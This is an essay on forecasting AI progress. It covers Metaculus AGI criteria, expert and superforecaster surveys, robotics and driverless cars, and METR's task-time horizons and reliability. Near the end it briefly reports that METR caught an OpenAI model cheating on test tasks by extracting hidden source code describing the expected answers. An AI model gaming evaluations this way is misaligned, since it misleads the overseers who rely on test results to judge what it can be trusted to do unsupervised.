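By early 2026, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge may have been the only test left for the lower milestone. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), a thin second-hand report, relays a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which the other three tests had reportedly been met. If he was right, the Turing test was not the hardest of the four after all.

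The forecasting question resolves when somebody demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that they have one. A company has little to gain from having its best model learn a forty-year-old game under the required conditions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether AI systems are unable to pass the game test or nobody has seriously tried. The question can therefore stay open long after AI has passed the level of general ability that the tests were meant to detect.

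The rule about a single system causes a similar problem. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT result. A single newer model could presumably do all three, but someone has to show it. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the single-system rule as the reasons for betting against. Such bets are sensible, but they are weak evidence of how capable people expect AI to be.

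Metaculus's early wording also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, so a model trained on much of the internet could have failed however good it was at mathematics. Metaculus has since dropped that limit. The rules can also be too lenient, because a developer could train one model specifically on the four tests, and it might count as unified while being of little use for anything else.

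The resolution date is the day someone first publicly describes the qualifying system, which may be well before anyone rules that it qualifies. This helps explain why, on 26 October 2026, forecasters put a 25% chance on weakly general AI having arrived by 23 September. Some of these forecasts may be out of date, but some forecasters probably think that a qualifying system already exists and has yet to be formally confirmed.

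### An AGI forecast that leaves out physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute instead has a panel of people judge whether AGI has arrived. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

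For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same report instead defines AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets a higher standard of skill but drops the cost limit and the requirement to meet the standard in every occupation, so it doesn't accurately summarise the survey's definition.

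The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which experts give an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 80% of 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, if that chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

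Robotics can't explain a date this late, because the definition excludes physical work. The word "every" probably matters most. As with full automation of labor, the date depends on the hardest job, which here might be judge, psychotherapist or diplomat. Suppose there are 20 hard occupations and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each by 2040. If those chances were independent, the chance of mastering all 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. In reality one advance often helps with many jobs, so the true figure would lie between 12% and 90%. Even a forecaster who is optimistic about each job separately could therefore reasonably give a late date for all of them.

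Requiring a majority of the panel to agree may delay the date further. Panelists who distrust the term AGI, or who can point to one occupation where people are still better, may hold out for years.

Yet the definition does not require full automation, even of desk work. People could still do up to a tenth of the tasks in every job, and few employers would replace a worker with a system that costs five times as much.

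The same survey also asked about a partial capability, using METR's measure of an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the conditional date for AGI. For superforecasters, the dates were 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI. Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP asked one panel both questions, so its answers are better evidence that experts expect a long wait between AI doing well-defined tasks and mastering all desk work. However, the institute didn't directly ask panelists how long that wait would be.

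### Vote shares and probabilities

For LEAP's AGI question, panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree. In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute instead had panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and predict what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

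Readers objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. Someone could answer 23% for "rapid" because they are certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for that scenario, while giving it no chance of winning. Someone else might see a 23% chance that progress is unmistakably rapid and everyone votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. They could also answer 23%, because that is the average share across the two outcomes.

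One of the report's authors defended the use of probabilities, citing research on scoring forecasts by a group's later judgment, but agreed that the description should mention "best matching". By early December 2025, the institute had changed the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as closest to reality.

The scenarios were also controversial. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had to count that as "slow", the lowest option. The shares are therefore a poor basis for estimating when strong machine intelligence will arrive, even with the corrected description.

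### How earlier forecasts fared

Many forecasts of partial capabilities can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one that was clearly too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

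The forecast was off by only about three problems. A reader commented under the report that the set contained just 15, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the forecast implied about two. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, five successes are consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Another group's forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, surveyed 421 people, who mostly found the survey through its newsletter or X posts. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

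| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

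Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI progress. Their predictions were close on most of the benchmarks and too high on one, but they still predicted only about half of the actual revenue.

Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts over a longer period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took six to eighteen. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro result of 2025 as 53%, well above the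 institute's 33%, perhaps because the problem set changes. Both figures are far above what most panelists expected.

Todd partly blames the way he read benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects another two percentage points after the first rise will guess far too low. He also gave too much weight to the possibility that progress would return to its pre-2024 pace. Todd is partly assessing his own record in this review, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he does include his misses.

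Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. But superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### From benchmark errors to automation dates

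People who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be too cautious about full automation, but that depends on why they give late dates. Some expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, and the past two years are strong evidence against that view. Others expect scores to rise quickly but don't think high scores bring machines much closer to doing whole jobs. Epoch AI describes disagreement on this last point as a crucial difference between the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had a median of around 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades.

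In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year of results from one self-selected group can't settle much, but the first group's record on benchmarks gives no reason to prefer their earlier dates.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what full automation requires. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are clean and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration as one of the field's main weaknesses, and no forecasts of full automation have resolved. The revenue figures are better evidence for early dates than the benchmark scores, because customers pay for systems they find useful.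 But they may be paying for tools that help their staff rather than replace them.

If strong machine intelligence arrives early, the gap between it and full automation could grow. Suppose a forecaster expected strong machine intelligence in 2035 and full automation in 2055, and the first arrives in 2030. If the remaining work still takes 20 years, full automation comes in 2050. If all progress is twice as fast as expected, the remaining work takes 10 years and full automation comes in 2040. If full automation depends on something that AI progress doesn't speed up, such as how fast factories can build robots, it may still come in 2055, and the gap grows to 25 years. Metaculus users seem to lean towards the second case, at least for the model car, because between July and October 2026 they brought the later date forward by about twice as much as the earlier one.

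## Why the last tasks take longest, and why many of them are physical

Strong machine intelligence arrives when machines can do many kinds of task, but full automation has to wait for the slowest one. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ are the dates at which machines become able to do each of n tasks, the date of full automation is

T_full = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Full automation requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the few hardest tasks and hardly at all on the typical one. Two forecasters can therefore agree about when machines will do half of all tasks and still disagree by decades about when they will do all of them.

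### How much the tail matters

The table compares two ways the dates might vary across tasks. In the first, they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years from now and a standard deviation of 5 years. In the second, the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 years, so its logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.8. Machines can do a given share of tasks after 10 + 5z years in the first case and 10·e^(0.8z) years in the second, where z is 0 for half of the tasks, 1.28 for 90%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%.

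| Share of tasks machines can do | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 16 years | 28 years |
| 99% | 22 years | 64 years |
| 99.9% | 25 years | 118 years |

Going from 90% to 99% takes about 5 years in the first case and 36 in the second. The lognormal curve is the more natural guess if difficulties multiply. For example, if a task needs three times the usual training data and each hour of data takes three times as long to collect, collecting the data takes nine times as long.

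On both curves, machines can do a tenth of the tasks after about 3.6 years and half after 10. Someone who had watched AI improve up to the halfway point would have little idea which curve was right, and so whether 99% was 12 or 54 years away.

In 2018, AI researchers gave forecasts with a long tail of this kind. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete survey responses from people at that summer's ICML, IJCAI and HLAI, a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI systems would be able to match a typical human at 50% of the tasks people are paid to do within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. A lognormal curve with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 0.7 passes almost exactly through these points.

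The answers show what researchers believed before large language models took off, and they don't deserve much weight as forecasts now. Respondents also thought that machines could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, which seems like a lot and may mean that they had fairly simple tasks in mind. But they clearly expected the last tasks to take a long time to automate. Fifteen of them gave answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues read as "never" for 99% of tasks, while only five gave such answers for 50%.

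The predicted dates depended heavily on which conference respondents attended. After adjustment for respondents' roles, regions and gender, HLAI attendees' predicted waits were about 30% shorter than other respondents' for AI that could do half of all tasks, and 46% shorter for AI that could do 99%. For a single system that could do 99% of tasks by itself, they were 54% shorter. HLAI attendees were also less uncertain. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI are probably enthusiasts, but they may also have expected the last tasks to take less time because they believed one general method would solve many tasks together.

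### If one method solves many tasks

The spread of 0.8 in the lognormal example could come from two sources. Nobody knows how fast AI will progress overall, and that uncertainty moves the dates of all tasks together. Some tasks are also harder than others. Only the differences between tasks create a tail, and a simple model separates the two:

ln Tᵢ = ln 10 + 0.8·(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·εᵢ)

Z stands for overall progress and is the same for every task, while εᵢ is specific to task i. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ measures how closely the tasks' dates move together. For a given Z, the spread between tasks is 0.8·√(1−ρ).

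With ρ = 0, the result is the long tail in the table. With ρ = 0.75, the spread between tasks falls to 0.4, and if overall progress is average, machines can do 90% of tasks after 17 years and 99% after 25. If overall progress is one standard deviation faster than average, these waits halve. The time between machines being able to do half of the tasks and 99% of them falls from 54 years to 15, or to less than 8 in the fast case, even though the forecaster is just as uncertain about any single task.

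The 2018 respondents seem to have expected something like this. They predicted that a collection of narrow systems, each built for one task, would be able to do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. They predicted that a single broadly capable system would take longer to reach 90%, at 32.5 years, but would also reach 99% in 50. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take the general system 17.5 years, compared with 25 for the narrow ones.

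AI has since developed as this argument requires, at least for desk work. The same large language models write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions, without a new method for each. But correlation among most tasks is not enough. If a general method covers 95% of tasks and does little for the other 5%, the date of full automation still depends on that 5%, however quickly the rest are automated.

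### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

A general method may fail at tasks that people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could be good at board games and intelligence tests while lacking a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at perception and movement, so people do these things without noticing how much is involved, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

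Dan Mayland, interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, used this observation to correct his instincts about mathematics. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, twice the median for experts and for superforecasters. OpenAI has since announced such a solution. The question is still formally open because the Clay Mathematics Institute will award the prize only after the solution has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

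In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected machines to wire a new house ten years before they solved one of these mathematics problems. Robots are still learning to plug in cables, so if OpenAI's proof holds up, the mathematics came first.

AI also nearly matches the best human forecasters. An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by a margin far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

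These results also give a reason to doubt the AI Impacts respondents who named desk jobs among the last to be automated. If they judged difficulty by how much training a person needs, they probably underestimated how hard plumbing is to automate. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for non-physical AGI suggests that some desk tasks will also take a long time to automate.

### Where robots stand

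Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* grades what autonomous robots could do in 2026, using whichever robot is best at each task. The grades run from early research to production deployment.

| Task | Stage | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable; Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Paying customers, in small zones of a few cities |
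| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Robots can do parts of the job, but none can do all of it |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | Robots have plugged cables only into ports that are easy to reach |
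| Assembling furniture | Early research | A robot positions one type of plank and a person does the screwing |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No robot has made pasta or a salad from start to finish |

Of these tasks, furniture assembly is the most like assembling the model car, which the higher Metaculus milestone may depend on. Robots do well where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit them, or where small errors don't matter. A robot hand reaching for a glass has to be more precise than a delivery robot, which can be ten centimetres off its path without harm.

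### Why physical tasks take so long

Training data is scarcer for robots than for language models. People had already written the text that language models learn from, but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hard a hand presses on a jar lid or what happens when the lid sticks. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of future progress depends partly on high-quality data, and to work safely, a robot needs an immense amount of it for every new task.

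That may be too gloomy, because general methods have begun to work on physical tasks too. Epoch AI reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now adapts a model with broad prior training. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with specialists trained on single tasks, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the general model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of its "Robot Olympics" tasks, which included using a key, but its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. Epoch AI regards coping with new objects and rooms as the main bottleneck, and most demonstrations don't show whether a robot can do this.

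Testing is slow too. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,000 consecutive successes, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. At ten minutes per attempt, that takes one robot 500 hours, or 25 days if it works 20 hours a day, and a substantial change to its software may require starting the count again. A hundred robots could finish in five hours, but somebody has to build them, reset the scene after each attempt and repair whatever breaks. Simulation helps, but it is less accurate for the forces between a hand and an object than for movement through a building.

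How reliable a robot has to be depends on what happens when it fails. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The other 1% presumably needed refolding, but a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable for a robot cook if each failure spilled hot oil. Companies can reduce the danger by keeping people away from the robot, as Amazon does with Vulcan, but that isn't possible for a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed.

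Robot prices range from $13,500 for Unitree's G1 humanoid to $130,000 for Figure's and an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 for a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at a task. A robot that works 20 hours a day can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower, though Epoch AI argues that the longer day makes up for the slower speed. Figure's robot sorted parcels at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, so it would do about five hours of human work in a 20-hour day. Speed matters much less in a home where nobody is waiting for the laundry.

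Even if a robot could do everything, building it in large numbers would take years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Even if humanoid makers bought the entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year.

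Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If manufacturers made 10 million in 2030 and doubled production every year after, the total would pass a billion in 2036. Billions of people do physical work, so even with growth this fast, it would take most of a decade after a capable robot exists to build one for every manual worker.

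Most of that delay is in adoption rather than feasibility, because a few thousand excellent robots would be enough to show that machines could do the work. But production also affects what robots can do, since larger fleets collect more data and speed up testing.

### Forecasts, and what cheap thinking could change

Forecasters have become more optimistic about affordable robots. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (shown alongside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024). By July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* was 74%, with 112 forecasters. Some humanoids already meet the price limit, so the forecast mostly depends on whether robots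 can learn from video, and a robot that can may still do few tasks well.

Opinions differ more on when such robots will be useful at home. Experts featured in the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) think the hardest technical breakthroughs have already happened, but expect domestic robots to need more work. Fortune (2026) describes a Bank of America forecast that humanoids will enter warehouses and factories first, and households in the 2040s. Yet 23 Metaculus users expected sales of about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Both dates are weak evidence, because the Metaculus estimate comes from so few forecasters and the bank's clients may want to invest in robots.

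In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoid robots experimental because of their energy use, speed, cost and limited dexterity, but sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more sceptical about the pace, pointing out that technologies that reshaped the economy, such as electrification and container shipping, needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. His argument is about economic transformation, so it applies much more to adoption than to whether a robot can do the work.

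The strongest reason to think that physical tasks would be automated soon after the others is that strong machine intelligence would itself work on robotics. Cheap AI engineers could write control software, build better simulators, label video, design parts that are easier to manufacture and look for new suppliers. Software can already partly make up for crude hardware, since Physical Intelligence's robots do precise work with simple grippers. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion of robot production, and they set aside the possibility that robots help to build more robots. They expect that such help would shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production.

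How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work is cognitive and how much is physical. Suppose that robots good enough for nearly all manual work are 15 years away at today's pace, with nine years of design, programming and analysis and six of physical trials and construction. If AI makes the cognitive work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the wait falls to 6.9 years. Instantaneous cognitive work would save only another 0.9 years. Better thinking can also reduce the number of trials, so six years is not a firm minimum. But anyone who expects such robots to follow within months has to explain how nearly all of the physical work could be avoided. Feedback from automated AI research could speed up the cognitive work further, but the remaining physical work would still take time.

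### What self-driving cars suggest

Driving has a much longer public record than most physical tasks attempted with AI. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by the US military research agency DARPA. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless ride service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the minivan's journey.

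Experts did not foresee all of this delay. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted test questions about events that might plausibly happen within about three years, and they chose level-four cars by the end of 2019 and level-five cars by the end of 2021. Waymo's cars are still at level four, which means they drive themselves within a limited area or set of conditions. A level-five car can drive itself anywhere a person can drive.

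Learning to handle rare situations took many of those years. Steering along an empty motorway is most of driving by distance, but a driver also has to deal with a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a lorry. Companies then had to show that their cars were safe. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the same arithmetic as for the robot's 3,000 attempts, a company would need around 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars matched human drivers. Minor crashes are more common, so a company can use them to assess safety sooner, but only if they are a good guide to fatal ones.

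Waymo then expanded city by city. Its weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to *Waymo*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. Uber provides more passenger trips in half an hour than Waymo did in that week. Waymo's service reached its 14th city in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California alone, the cars completed about 357,000 rides a week in September, but they drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Police officers and firefighters in San Francisco still occasionally have to deal with stuck cars.

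LEAP's forecasters disagree about how quickly driverless cars will spread. The cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 7.3% for 2027. Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulators, factories and individual cities delay its use. Waymo grew tenfold in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026, which would put its share below 2.7% if the size of the market hadn't changed. The share would still have to at least nearly triple to reach the experts' median, which is possible given that earlier growth.

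Self-driving cars are an imperfect comparison for other physical work. Driving is unusually dangerous, and a company can't redesign the roads as it can a warehouse. A company can deploy a towel-folding robot while it is still clumsy, and use it to earn money and collect data. For most of this period, engineers also developed self-driving cars without the general models that robot companies now start from. These differences suggest that many physical tasks will take much less than 25 years.

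But driving is easier in one important respect, because a car has to avoid hitting things, while a robot's hands have to touch them with the right force for each object. Different tasks can advance at the same time, so a 25-year delay for each wouldn't add up to centuries. But the delay would start from the first convincing demonstration, and nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated a robot assembling furniture or cooking a meal from a new recipe. At the pace of self-driving cars, robots that can do those tasks would reach the public after 2050.

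## From passing a task to doing a job unsupervised

Much office work requires no physical labor, so the limits of robotics can't explain why AI that is good at it would still need people. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that AI systems could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. They mostly had the knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. AI has improved greatly since then, but a company that leaves a task to AI unsupervised still needs the result to be right almost every time.

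### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. AI agents then attempt each task several times, usually with the same instructions. The current suite has about 230 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

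For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The probability of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length t gives the horizon at any success rate p as h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h·(1/99)^(1/β).

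A 16-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which works out to one doubling every 4.7 months. Estimates vary with the period covered: the original analysis put the doubling time at about seven months, using models from 2019 to early 2025, while METR (2026) found 89 days for models since 2024. Four months is a reasonable middle figure for recent progress.

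A 50% success rate saves less work than it seems to, because someone has to check every attempt to find the failures. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours, checking the agent's attempt takes two, and the employee redoes every failed task from scratch. At 50% success, the company spends an average of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours of staff time per task. At 99%, it spends 2.08 hours, nearly all of it on checking, and can consider whether to check at all. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that some critical, hard-to-verify tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take more work to fix.

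### How long reliability takes to catch up

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of how success falls with length. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its probability of success is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

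Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is h·ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon is 0.32 times h at 80% and 0.0145 times h at 99%, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Its 99% horizon must grow 69-fold, or 6.1 doublings, to reach 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, 99% reliability trails 50% reliability by about 24 months. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) takes another 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year.

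Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in the spring of 2026, did worse at high reliability than Ord's model implies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and the aggregator Blockchain News reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The first figure is more than five times the second, while Ord's model implies a ratio of about three. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

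A logistic curve through the two Mythos figures has β ≈ 0.845. Its 99% horizon is about 4 minutes, and the lag is 7.8 doublings, or 31 months. The lag is longer if the true 50% horizon was above 16 hours. At 24 hours, with the same 80% horizon, the lag would be 39 months.

Another candidate, the Weibull curve, extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves also pass through the Mythos 80% figure.

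| Curve | 99% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 14 minutes | 18 months | 24 months | 43 months |
| Logistic | 4 minutes | 23 months | 31 months | 55 months |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 26 months | 35 months | 62 months |

The choice of curve can matter more than this. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after seeing Weibull fits to METR's data. He reported a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one. At the four-month doubling pace, that difference adds 17 months to the lag. Both curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

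All these lags assume that the whole curve moves towards longer tasks at a steady pace without changing shape. Some evidence supports the unchanged shape. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (207 and 204 days), and METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But the pace may not be steady. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 31-month lag would shrink to about 22 months.

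A system that could do any job would have no limit on task length, which is a good argument for expecting growth in task length to speed up at some point. The METR author who makes this argument also warns that much depends on the details. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, changing only the assumption about this speed-up can move the arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's programmers, from 2028 to 2050.

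### Why nobody has measured 99%

METR calls all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Measurements below 16 hours are also very uncertain. Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

Much of the noise comes from the human timings. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Failures on very easy tasks also distort the curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record, and its 80% horizon rose from roughly one hour to over two. On a logistic curve, that change cuts the 99% lag from nearly four years to under two and a half. Most of the other reasonable corrections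 METR tried also bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together, so the 31 months for Mythos may be too long.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, more than METR has in its suite. The arithmetic is the same as for the robots' 3,000 trials, but with a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

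Cheating by agents makes this harder still. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR treats such attempts, the model's 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. METR considers neither number reliable. For anyone who wants the model to do a job unsupervised, the cheating itself is probably a bigger worry than the uncertainty in its horizon.

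The percentages are also averages across tasks, and a model's reliability varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could hand over the first group now, without waiting for a 99% horizon of three hours. Some unsupervised work could then start years earlier than the calculated lag implies, but people would still have to do the other tasks.

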